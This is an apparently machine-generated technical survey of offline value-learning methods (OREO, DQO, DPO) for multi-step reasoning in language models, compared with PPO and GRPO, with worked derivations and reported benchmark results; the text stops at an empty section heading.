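# Offline value learning for multi-step reasoning in language models, compared with PPO and GRPO

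## Reasoning as a sequence of decisions, and how PPO and GRPO train on it

Large language models learn to solve multi-step problems in mathematics and programming partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the text that led to correct ones. Most developers do this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), both of which need new attempts from the model as it changes. Offline value learning instead uses a fixed collection of scored attempts to train a model to estimate how likely a partial solution is to end in a correct answer. Developers can use the estimate to fine-tune the language model or to guide a search among candidate solutions. Value learning is decades old in reinforcement learning, but researchers have applied it to language-model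 reasoning mainly since 2024, and comparisons with PPO and GRPO are equally recent.

A *trace*, in what follows, is one recorded attempt at a problem: the prompt, the reasoning steps and the final answer.

### A solution as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, describe this as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism for sequential choice. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The transition is deterministic because the new state is the old one with the token appended. The only randomness therefore comes from sampling tokens from the model, whereas in robotics or card games the environment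 can also be random. Some methods use a coarser action, a *step* such as a line or a sentence, and the same formalism applies.

The reward usually comes only at the end, when an outcome verifier compares the final answer with the known one, or runs a program against unit tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A solution of two thousand tokens therefore gets a single number, which doesn't identify the line where the reasoning went wrong. Finding that line is the problem of credit assignment, and values are one way to approach it.

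Suppose a model is solving 12 × 15 − 30, whose answer is 150. It starts with the correct line "12 × 15 = 180" in 60% of its attempts and with the wrong line "12 × 15 = 170" in the other 40%. After the correct line, it reaches 150 in 90% of attempts. After the wrong line, it reaches 150 in 10% of attempts, by correcting the mistake later.

- The *Q-function* gives the expected future reward after a particular next step. It is 0.9 for the correct line and 0.1 for the wrong one.
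- The *value* V of the bare prompt averages over what the model would do next: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.
- The *advantage* is Q minus V, so the correct line has an advantage of +0.32 and the wrong line −0.48.

Since appending text is deterministic and intermediate steps earn no reward, the Q-value of writing a line equals the value V of the text with that line added. A model that can value partial solutions can therefore rank candidate next steps. However, these values are specific to one policy. If training makes the model better at subtraction, the 0.9 rises, and an estimate based on the older model's attempts will be too low.

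Training on reward alone can pull a model far from the fluent text it started with. The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, write the resulting objective as

J(π) = E[ r(trace) − β · log( π(trace) / π_ref(trace) ) ],

where the expectation runs over traces that the policy π generates, r is the reward, π_ref is the *reference policy* from which training starts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the arithmetic problem, a policy that opened with the correct line 90% of the time, with later steps unchanged, would lift the expected reward from 0.58 to 0.82. Its divergence from the reference is about 0.23. At β = 0.1 the penalty costs 0.02 and the change is well worth making; at β = 1 it costs 0.23 and eats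 nearly the whole gain.

The best policy under this objective has a closed form, which is the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(Q/β) and rescaled to sum to one. For the opening line, the correct product then has a probability of 77% at β = 1 and above 99.9% at β = 0.1. Strictly, Q in this formula also includes future penalties, and the matching V is called the *soft value*. Several of the offline methods start from the soft Bellman equation, which relates soft values at successive steps to the policy's probabilities.

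### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is used to train a language model, the current model starts each round by writing a batch of traces, and the verifier or a reward model scores them. A second network, the *critic*, then predicts a value for every prefix of every trace.

From these predictions the algorithm estimates an advantage for each token. The basic quantity is the surprise at one position,

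δ = r + γ · V(next state) − V(current state),

with γ a discount on later reward. If the critic were perfect and γ were 1, the line "12 × 15 = 180" would produce δ = 0.90 − 0.58 = +0.32, exactly the advantage worked out above. PPO commonly adds up the surprises at later positions too, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ at each position (generalised advantage estimation). At λ = 0 the estimate rests wholly on the critic's view of the next state. With λ and γ both at 1 it becomes the reward that the trace actually earned minus the critic's value at the current point, which depends less on the critic and varies more from trace to trace. The critic learns alongside, by regression on the returns in the same batch.

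The update then makes tokens with positive advantage more probable and tokens with negative advantage less probable. To limit the change, PPO takes the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability under the model that generated the batch, and clips it to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. With that setting, if a token had probability 0.50 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.60 does not improve the objective further. If its advantage was negative, the same is true of lowering its probability below 0.40. PPO does not clip the ratio's effect when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty. After a few passes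 over the batch, PPO discards it and generates the next one with the updated model.

In a language model, the critic is typically another model about as large as the policy, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train accurately, because it must predict a value at every token while the reward appears only at the last one. Any error in its predictions directly affects the advantages.

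### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which removes PPO's critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that answer. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward at each token. The original experiments used 64 answers per question and a KL coefficient of β = 0.04. Dropping the critic cuts the number of large models in memory from three to two, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, since an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other answers in its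 group.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer receives an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one receives (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero across the group, so each answer with the rarer outcome gets an advantage of larger magnitude.

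If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean. Every difference is then zero, and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). More generally, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if k of G answers are correct, the update for that prompt points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and its size scales with √(k(G − k))/G, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is largest when half the answers are correct.

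Groups whose answers all get the same reward provide no training signal, and they are common. Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of some 215,000 problems with recorded solve rates. The loss is heavy on hard problems. When a model solves a problem one time in twenty, about 66% of its groups of eight contain no correct answer. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, filters out these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This restores the signal per batch, but the text generated for the discarded groups is never used for training.

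The other weakness is that every step in an attempt receives the same credit. An attempt that writes "12 × 15 = 180" and then "180 − 30 = 140" fails, and in the group above both lines would receive −0.58, even though the multiplication is correct. Over many groups this error tends to average out, because the correct product appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but the noise means that training needs more samples. A learned value could assign the two lines different credit within a single attempt, if it is accurate.

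### Offline, off-policy and online training

Papers in this area differ in where their traces come from, and the labels are slippery.

*Online* (or on-policy) training uses traces that the current model generates. *Off-policy* training uses traces from another model or an older version of the same one, and new traces may still be added during training. *Offline* training is off-policy training on a fixed set of traces, all collected before training began.

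The difference between online and off-policy training is a matter of degree. PPO makes several passes over each batch, so by the second pass the model differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. Some versions of GRPO reuse batches in the same way. In *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025) instead generated traces with a copy of the model whose weights were refreshed only every few updates. Their off-policy GRPO matched or beat the standard version. Wang and colleagues' ReVal keeps recent traces in a buffer and trains on each about twice. Both methods are off-policy but not offline, because they keep collecting new traces from a model that is only slightly out of date.

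Mroueh and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward. The bound weakens as the model in training moves away from the model that produced the traces. A short lag between the two keeps the distance small. With a fixed data set, the distance tends to grow as training changes the model, until the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. Value-based methods can have stronger guarantees. Yuan and colleagues prove that their method, TBRM, converges to a near-optimal policy from arbitrary off-policy data, under standard assumptions about what the model can represent. But their experiments drew fresh traces for each update, so their benchmark gains over PPO and GRPO are evidence only about TBRM as an online method.

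An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* isolates the effect of where the training data comes from. It used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which generates several answers per problem, keeps those that the verifier accepts, and trains the model to imitate them. The standard version samples all its answers from the initial model, while the online version samples from the model as it trains. In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two were comparable early on, while the model still resembled its starting point, but the online version later did clearly better on both benchmarks. Both used the same update rule, so the gap comes from the traces. A replay method that outperforms GRPO may therefore not do so when trained on a frozen data set. Poor results from offline imitation also don't show that offline value learning would fail, because value learning extracts more from each trace. Offline results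 also depend heavily on *coverage*, which is how well the fixed traces include the solutions that a better policy would write.

### Why train on fixed traces at all

The first reason is that generating text takes up much of the training time. Models generate text one token at a time, and a batch has to wait for its longest answers, so machines that finish early stand idle. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements that put generation at roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time of a training step. The paper's own runs gave 49% on a workload with short responses and 58% on one with long reasoning. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72%. The share varies with the workload, but generation was the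 largest single phase in both 2026 studies.

If generation takes 70% of a step, removing it makes the step at most a little over three times as fast. Someone still has to generate and score the fixed traces beforehand, and an offline method may need more updates or end at a lower score. Offline training looks most worthwhile when many training runs share one collection of traces, or when each attempt takes a lot of time and compute, as with software agents that make dozens of tool calls.

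The second reason is that failed traces carry information, which rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards. Suppose we record a hundred attempts at 12 × 15 − 30 in the proportions assumed earlier, so that 54 of the 60 that begin with the correct product succeed, as do 4 of the 40 that begin with the wrong one. The method imitates only the 58 successes. This helps, because 54 of them (93%) begin with the correct product, compared with 60% of all attempts. But it also imitates the four lucky recoveries, including their wrong products, with the same weight as the sound solutions. It discards the 42 failures, which are needed to calculate that attempts succeed 90% of the time after the correct product and 10% after the wrong one.

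Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does use failures. It needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, measured against the reference policy. Its loss compares whole answers, so it does not explicitly estimate which step made the difference. A value function fitted to all hundred traces can estimate this without pairs or further sampling.

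### PPO and GRPO in 2026 practice

Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, describes GRPO as the optimiser behind most open-source reasoning models, but implementations vary considerably. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses groups of eight and sets β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) also drops the KL penalty, because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs, and it omits the division by the standard deviation. Value methods built on the KL-penalised objective need β above zero, because the penalty links their values to the policy's probabilities. A benchmark table may therefore compare a model that was penalised for moving away from its starting point with one that was not.

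The role of reinforcement learning in post-training has also changed. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace this change from InstructGPT in 2022, which used PPO against a model of human preferences, to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, which made large-scale GRPO central. Llama 3, in 2024, used no online reinforcement learning. Its developers ran six rounds of rejection sampling, imitation and DPO, using the best models from each round to generate new traces for the next. Developers of several 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, train specialists in separate domains and then merge them into one student. Fresh samples are central to this method too, because the student learns to match the relevant specialist token by token on traces it writes itself.

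PPO is being used again for long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many rounds of tool use. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2 because attempts ran so long that the team had to cut them into pieces, which were hard to average as a group. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for using PPO to train a coding model. It adds that a critic can use test results during training that the policy never sees, and that having a critic makes it possible to penalize a single bad tool call without penalizing the whole attempt.

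PPO's critic may not be reliable on long tasks. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which promotes a rival optimiser, compared PPO and GRPO on tasks of increasing length. On tasks with a minimum of five turns, PPO scored 90.63% and GRPO 85.42%. With a minimum of ten, PPO scored 56.25% and GRPO 67.71%. With a minimum of fifteen, GRPO scored 40.63%, while PPO became ineffective because its critic never learned a reliable value from a reward given only at the end of the task.

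## Fitting a policy and a value function to fixed traces: OREO and DQO

Two methods published in late 2024 fine-tune a language model on a fixed set of traces while a second network, similar to PPO's critic, learns the value of every partial solution in them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduced OREO (Offline REasoning Optimization), and *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DQO (Direct Q-function Optimization). Both methods are based on the soft Bellman equation.

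### The soft Bellman equation

Let s be a partial solution and s′ the same text with one more step added. Taking the step earns a reward r, which is zero until the last step, and incurs the KL penalty β log(π/π_ref) for that step. The soft value V*(s′) covers everything that comes afterwards. At s, the best policy chooses its probabilities to maximise the average of

r + V*(s′) − β log( π(step | s) / π_ref(step | s) ).

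The solution is the closed form from the previous section, with r + V*(s′) in the place of Q:

π*(step | s) = π_ref(step | s) · exp( (r + V*(s′)) / β ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting this policy back into the quantity above gives β log Z(s) for every step, so β log Z(s) is the soft value V*(s). Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the soft Bellman equation:

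V*(s) − V*(s′) = r − β log( π*(step | s) / π_ref(step | s) ).

The reward r is zero at an intermediate step, so the value rises exactly when the best policy makes that step more likely than the reference policy does. The rise equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference policy's.

Suppose that β = 0.5 and that the reference policy has two equally likely next steps. After the better one it reaches a correct answer 80% of the time, and after the worse one 20% of the time. If p is the reference policy's success rate from some point, applying the formula for Z to all possible endings at once gives a soft value of β log(p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p). This is 0.905 after the better step and 0.412 after the worse one. Before the choice, the soft value is 0.5 · log(0.5 · exp(0.905/0.5) + 0.5 · exp(0.412/0.5)) = 0.717. The best policy takes the better step 73%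 of the time, and the equation holds for both steps:

| | Better step | Worse step |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate afterwards, reference policy | 80% | 20% |
| Soft value afterwards, V*(s′) | 0.905 | 0.412 |
| Probability under the reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability under the best policy | 0.7285 | 0.2715 |
| V*(s) − V*(s′) | −0.188 | 0.305 |
| −β log(π*/π_ref) | −0.188 | 0.305 |

The soft value after the better step is above 0.8 because it is measured under the best policy, which also makes better choices later. From there, that policy succeeds 96.7% of the time and incurs an expected penalty of 0.062, so the soft value is 0.967 − 0.062 = 0.905.

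Wang and colleagues also prove the converse by adapting a 2017 result on "path consistency" from general reinforcement learning. If a policy and a value function satisfy the equation for every partial solution and every possible next step, they are the optimal policy and its value function. A developer can therefore train both networks by reducing the mismatch between the equation's two sides. The equation also holds for each step separately, no matter which model wrote the step. This makes it attractive for offline training, because old traces are in principle as good as new ones for checking it. However, a fixed data set contains only a tiny part of the possible partial solutions and next steps, and for the rest the result depends on how the networks generalise.

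Adding up the equation from any point to the end of a trace cancels all the values in between:

V*(s_t) = R − β log( π*(rest of trace) / π_ref(rest of trace) ),

where R is the final reward. In the example, starting from the prompt, a correct trace must satisfy 0.717 = 1 − 0.5 · log(ratio), so the best policy makes it 1.76 times as likely as the reference policy does. It makes a wrong trace 0.24 times as likely. All correct traces get the same factor, including those that took the worse step and recovered by luck.

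Both papers settled on a smaller β, 0.03, which makes the factor in the example 2.0 for correct traces and around 10⁻¹⁴ for wrong ones. The ideal policy is then practically the reference policy restricted to its correct answers, which is also the distribution that rejection-sampling fine-tuning imitates. With unlimited traces and a flexible enough model, all these methods would therefore learn nearly the same policy. If OREO or DQO beats rejection sampling, it must be because of how each method learns and generalises from limited data.

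### OREO's two losses

OREO applies the summed form of the equation at every token. Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of token t. The value network minimises the average over positions of

( V(s_t) − R + β · (ℓ_t + all later ℓ) )²,

which is an ordinary regression. The target for each partial solution is the reward that the trace earned, minus the KL penalty on the rest of the trace. The language model minimises nearly the same expression:

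( V(s_t) − R + β · ℓ_t + β · stop[all later ℓ] )² + α · (KL regulariser).

The stop-gradient, written as stop[ ], makes the later log-ratios count as fixed numbers during training, so each squared term adjusts the probability of only one token. Without it, every term in the average would adjust the probability of the last token in a trace, but only one would adjust that of the first. The regulariser is the KL divergence between the model's next-token distribution and the reference policy's, averaged over the positions in the trace. Wang and colleagues added it for stability, with a weight of α = 0.01. It compares the two models on the whole vocabulary, whereas the squared terms contain only the probabilities of tokens in the traces.

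At the start of training the model equals the reference policy, so every log-ratio is zero and the value network learns plain success rates. In the example these are 0.5 before the choice, 0.8 after the better step and 0.2 after the worse one. The policy update then weights each step by R − V(s_t), which is PPO's advantage with λ = 1 and no discount. If a failed trace opened with the better step, and everything after the opening counts as one more step, the opening gets a weight of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the remainder gets 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. If the trace opened with the worse step, the remainder gets only −0.2, because the attempt was probably going to fail anyway. GRPO would give both parts of each trace the same weight.

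The trace that failed later still penalises the good opening by 0.5. The average push is +0.3, because 80% of the traces that contain the opening succeed, and each of those pushes it up by 0.5. OREO therefore improves credit assignment by giving each position its own baseline, but a single trace can still penalise a sound step.

As training proceeds, the log-ratios grow and offset the difference between reward and value. The gradient on each token shrinks as the equation comes closer to holding, so the loss has a finite target for each trace. At β = 0.03, however, that target is very far from the starting point for failed traces, so in practice how far the model moves depends on the number of training passes.

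Wang and colleagues tested two variants. The step-level variant treats a whole line or sentence as one action, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The response-level variant trains the policy on the equation only once per trace, from the prompt. On GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), the response-level variant did worse than the token-level one, while the step-level variant did about as well, and slightly better on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned values add noise to the token-level updates. They still used the token-level loss for their main experiments because it doesn't require cutting solutions into steps.

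### DQO's losses

Ji and colleagues started from soft actor-critic, an established reinforcement-learning algorithm with separate networks for the policy, the Q-function and the value. They removed the Q-network by solving the closed form for Q:

Q(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s).

The language model's own log-probabilities, together with a value network, thus serve as the Q-function. (Ji and colleagues count β log π_ref as part of the reward, which is why the reference policy does not appear in this formula.) Substituting it into the usual loss for a Q-function gives

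( V(s) + β log(π/π_ref) − r − V(s′) )²,

which is the square of the mismatch in the soft Bellman equation for a single token. In this form the target for almost every token depends on V(s′), the value network's own estimate one token later. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this bootstrapping. The real reward enters only at the last token, and an untrained value network gives poor targets everywhere else.

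DQO therefore replaces V(s′) with a λ-return. An n-step return adds up the actual rewards and penalties over the next n tokens and uses the value network to estimate the rest. The λ-return is a weighted average of these returns over all n, as in PPO's advantage estimate. At λ = 0 it is the one-step return, and at λ = 1 it sums the actual rewards and penalties over the rest of the trace.

DQO's other addition is importance weighting. The traces come from the reference policy, but the value network should estimate values for the policy in training, which generates the same traces with different probabilities. DQO therefore multiplies each trace's losses by π(trace)/π_ref(trace), capped at e ≈ 2.72 to keep a few traces from dominating. The weight has no lower limit, so a trace that training has made a tenth as likely counts a tenth as much, and failures that the model has already learned to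 avoid gradually drop out of the loss.

The weights determine which traces the networks fit best, because real networks do not satisfy the soft Bellman equation exactly. If they did, every mismatch would be zero and the weights would make no difference.

Wang and colleagues point out that OREO and DQO share a special case. In the published formulas, setting λ = 1 and dropping the importance weights turns DQO's policy loss into OREO's token-level loss without the KL regulariser, apart from how the two papers index the final token. The value losses also match. Since λ = 1 was DQO's best setting, the methods as used differ mainly in how they stabilise training, with OREO adding a regulariser and DQO weighting the traces.

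### DPO as the whole-trace case

Direct preference optimisation follows from the same equation if it holds only once per trace. From the prompt to the final answer, the summed form is

R = V*(prompt) + β log( π*(trace) / π_ref(trace) ).

DPO has no value network, so V*(prompt) is unknown. But two traces for the same prompt share it, and subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

R(better) − R(worse) = β log-ratio(better) − β log-ratio(worse).

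DPO then assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is the logistic function σ of the difference in their rewards. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss, −log σ of the right-hand side. DPO needs pairs because the unknown value cancels only when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's.

In the worked example, the reward for a correct answer is 1 higher than for a wrong one, so the right-hand side should equal 1, and 0.5 · (log 1.76 − log 0.24) comes to 1. OREO's squared error is smallest at this value. When an answer checker labels the pairs, the better answer wins every comparison, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the right-hand side grows past 1.

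Wang and colleagues derive DPO in this way to criticise it. They argue that a checker already supplies rewards, so building pairs wastes data, and that applying the equation only to whole traces gives up credit assignment among the steps. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) had used the same mathematics to reach a more favourable view of DPO. They showed that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. A model exponentiates and rescales its raw scores for the possible next tokens (the logits) to get probabilities, and the best policy's probabilities come from Q in the same way. One can therefore read the logits as Q-values and work backwards to a reward that would make them optimal.

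The reward that matches an untrained model's logits may be meaningless, so those logits don't necessarily measure whether a solution will be correct. DPO training changes the model until the matching reward explains the recorded preferences. Adding the same constant to all the logits at one position shifts Q and V together but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the policy alone determines only the advantage, Q minus V. OREO and DQO therefore train a separate network to estimate V.

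On this reading, β log(π/π_ref) for a single token is that token's advantage, and DPO assigns credit to tokens even though it compares whole answers. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, and the model's token-level advantages changed mainly at the two errors. They acknowledge that this example is qualitative, and words that contradict a source text are probably easier to detect than a wrong line in an algebraic derivation.

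The two positions are compatible. If the whole-trace equation held for every possible trace, it would fix the probability of every trace and therefore of every token. With only ten or twenty traces per problem, many of these probabilities remain undetermined, and a value at each position adds constraints. Comparing the response-level and token-level versions of OREO tests this fairly directly, because both use the same unpaired data and rewards. The response-level version scores lower, which suggests that DPO's weakness on mathematics isn't only due to its need for pairs. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Wang and colleagues tuned the regulariser separately for the step-level and response-level variants.

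Rafailov and colleagues also explained why DPO can make good answers less likely. On text sampled from the reference policy, the average log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence of the reference policy from the trained policy, so it falls below zero once the two differ. Many developers first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use the result as the reference policy. The preferred answers are then typical of the reference policy, so their probability has to drop on average. In mathematics, correct solutions would lose probability to text that nobody has checked.

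### Results on small models

The main results are for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the table below, KTO is related to DPO but trains on unpaired answers. DRO fits the same kind of equation as DQO but treats the whole response as a single action. AIME24 is the 2024 edition of a hard American school competition. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath-7B, MATH | Gemma-1.1-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B tuned on long traces, AIME24 |
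|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.5 | 46.8 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 50.3 | 47.2 | 53.6 | 23.1 |
| DPO | 49.2 | 47.2 | 63.5 | 17.4 |
| KTO | 48.3 | 46.9 | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| DRO | – | – | 62.9 | 17.0 |
| OREO | 52.5 | 49.2 | – | – |
| DQO | 49.4 (reproduction) | – | 64.5 | 25.3 |

The first two columns come from Wang and colleagues. They fine-tuned the 1.5B model on the worked solutions in the training sets, sampled ten answers to each of about 15,000 training problems, and trained on them with OREO for one pass. For the 7B model, which had already been fine-tuned on 776,000 examples, they sampled sixteen answers per problem and kept at most four correct and four wrong ones. OREO led on GSM8K as well, with 77.3% against 74.9% for rejection sampling on the smaller model and 85.9% against 83.6% on the larger. It led by about two points in all four settings, but the tables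 don't include the variation across repeated training runs, and with 1,319 test problems the sampling error on a single GSM8K score is more than one point.

OREO's largest gain was in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator in which an agent carries out household tasks. OREO trained a 2B model on five attempts per task. In rooms seen in training, the model completed 80.7% of tasks, barely more than the 79.3% for rejection sampling. In new rooms, it completed 79.1% of the 134 tasks, compared with 68.7% for rejection sampling and 69.4% for DPO. Wang and colleagues attribute the better generalisation to learning from the failed attempts.

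OREO was also run iteratively on the 1.5B model. After each round, the newly trained model generated the traces for the next. Accuracy rose through all three rounds, whereas accuracy with rejection sampling had begun to level off by the third. Each round is offline, but the full procedure needs fresh samples. The trained value network can also guide a beam search over candidate steps, which raised accuracy further.

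The last two columns come from Ji and colleagues, who sampled twenty answers per training problem. Before training on olympiad-level problems, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 4,096 long solutions by a stronger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to make its reasoning longer. The fine-tuned model then produced 178,380 traces, of which rejection sampling could use only the 44,506 correct ones. DQO used them all and reached 25.3% on AIME24, compared with 23.1% for rejection sampling. With thirty problems and thirty samples per problem, the difference is 20 correct attempts out of 900. On MATH, a much larger test set, DQO had a similar lead, 74.2% to 71.4%.

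The comparison with DPO and DRO helps to separate two possible sources of gain, learning from failures and valuing each token. On Gemma, which wrote fairly short solutions and failed most of the time, DPO and DRO came within two points of DQO on GSM8K, and all three beat rejection sampling by about ten points. Most of the gain there came from using failures, and valuing each token added little. On the long traces, DRO and DPO fell well behind rejection sampling, and DQO beat DRO by eight points on AIME24. DRO is the closest control for token-level values because it lacks them but has a similar loss and uses the same data. Its result supports the idea that assigning credit within a trace matters more as traces get longer, though the evidence comes from only one model.

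Results were mixed on another model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. DQO scored best on MATH and AIME24, but DPO was slightly ahead on GSM8K when the model sampled its answers, with 85.7% against 85.1%. Ji and colleagues also tuned DQO more than DPO, trying five values of β for DQO and DRO but two for DPO, whose settings they reused for KTO. They trained DQO for up to five passes and chose the best checkpoint, but trained DPO for a single pass. Offline training still took a fair amount of compute. On eight A100 processors, the long-trace experiment took about 12 hours with DQO, 8 with DPO and 1 with rejection sampling.

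The AIME24 experiment on Qwen2.5-Math seems to come from a later revision of the DQO paper, because Wang and colleagues listed only Qwen2-7B and Gemma among DQO's models when they described it in December 2024. No code was available, so they wrote their own implementation of DQO and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on OREO's data. It scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH, compared with OREO's 77.3% and 52.5%. On MATH it was also slightly worse than rejection sampling, which DQO beat in all of Ji and colleagues' main comparisons. The two losses are so similar that a gap of three points more likely reflects tuning and stabilisation than a basic difference between the methods. Wang and colleagues, who developed OREO, were also reproducing an early version of DQO, so their result doesn't settle which method is better.

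### What DQO's ablations imply about the learned values

Ji and colleagues tested the two additions to DQO on Gemma. Lowering λ from 1.0 to 0.95 reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 24.9% to 22.6% on MATH, and performance fell quickly as λ decreased. Because λ applies to every token, even a change of 0.05 compounds over a long solution. At 0.95, the weight on real outcomes halves about every 14 tokens, and a reward 200 tokens away has a weight of about 0.00003, so early in a solution the target consists almost entirely of the value network's own estimates.

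With a best λ of 1, DQO therefore worked best when its targets came from the actual outcome of each trace and the value network supplied only the baseline. Bootstrapping from the learned values did more harm than good. OREO works this way by design, since its losses always sum to the end of the trace. As a result, neither method combines parts of different traces, which is often the main reason to learn values. In the earlier example, a one-step target based on accurate values would give the better opening 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 even in a trace that failed later. With λ = 1, the opening gets −0.5 in that trace, and only averaging over many traces corrects the error.

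The ablation covers one model, one way of training the value network and single tokens as actions, so it doesn't rule out bootstrapping for reasoning. With whole lines as actions, a λ of 0.95 would reach much further along a solution, but Ji and colleagues did not test this.

The importance weights mattered about as much. Removing them from the policy loss lowered accuracy to between 56.0% and 58.7% on GSM8K, well below DPO's 63.5%, and to between 20.8% and 22.0% on MATH, depending on whether the value loss kept them. Removing them only from the value loss lowered accuracy by one point on GSM8K and 2.6 points on MATH. OREO works without such weights, but Wang and colleagues report no run without its KL regulariser, so it is unclear whether the regulariser has the same effect.

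### The missing comparison with PPO and GRPO

The main experiments in both papers compare OREO and DQO only with other offline methods, not with PPO or GRPO. Wang and colleagues describe PPO as too expensive for most users, and Ji and colleagues list it in a table of features but not in their results. The conference version of the OREO paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), adds a discussion of DRO but keeps the same baselines. The published scores thus support the claim that learning values from fixed traces can beat imitation and preference methods on small models, but they don't show how much accuracy a developer would gain or lose by choosing OREO or DQO over online training.

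Later publications haven't filled the gap. A survey, *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), lists GSM8K scores of 86.9% for OREO, 85.5% for PPO and 86.1% for GRPO in the same table. But the OREO score is for DeepSeekMath-7B and the other two are for a fine-tuned GLM4-9B, so the differences may come from the models. The survey's OREO score is also one percentage point higher than the 85.9% in the original paper.

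*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Choi et al., 2025) compares offline training with GRPO and its variant DAPO, and reports that its own offline method reaches similar accuracy in a fraction of the computing time. But that method has no value network, and the baselines do not include OREO or DQO. The baseline most similar to these two is an offline version of A*-PO, which estimates the soft value of the prompt and fits the equation over whole traces. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 44.8% on Qwen3-4B-Base, behind DPO at 47.9% and a plain offline policy gradient at 46.3%. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it averaged 46.0%, ahead of DPO at 45.6% but behind the policy gradient at 47.4%. Fitting a soft value therefore does not by itself guarantee an advantage over simpler offline methods, at least when the fit covers only whole traces.

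## Offline updates from step-level advantages and outcome labels, in mathematics and code

OREO and DQO train a policy and a value network together until they roughly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. A simpler approach first assigns each step or trace a training weight based on how good it is, then trains the language model to make text with high weights more likely and text with low weights less likely.

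Direct Advantage Policy Optimization takes this number from a learned value for every step. PCL-Reasoner-V1.5, Future Policy Approximation and a 2026 study of programming use only the outcome label for the finished answer or program. These outcome-only methods can serve as controls, because a method that uses step-level values should outperform them if those values help. The comparison is loose, since none of these papers trains both kinds of method on the same model and data.

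### A learned advantage for every step

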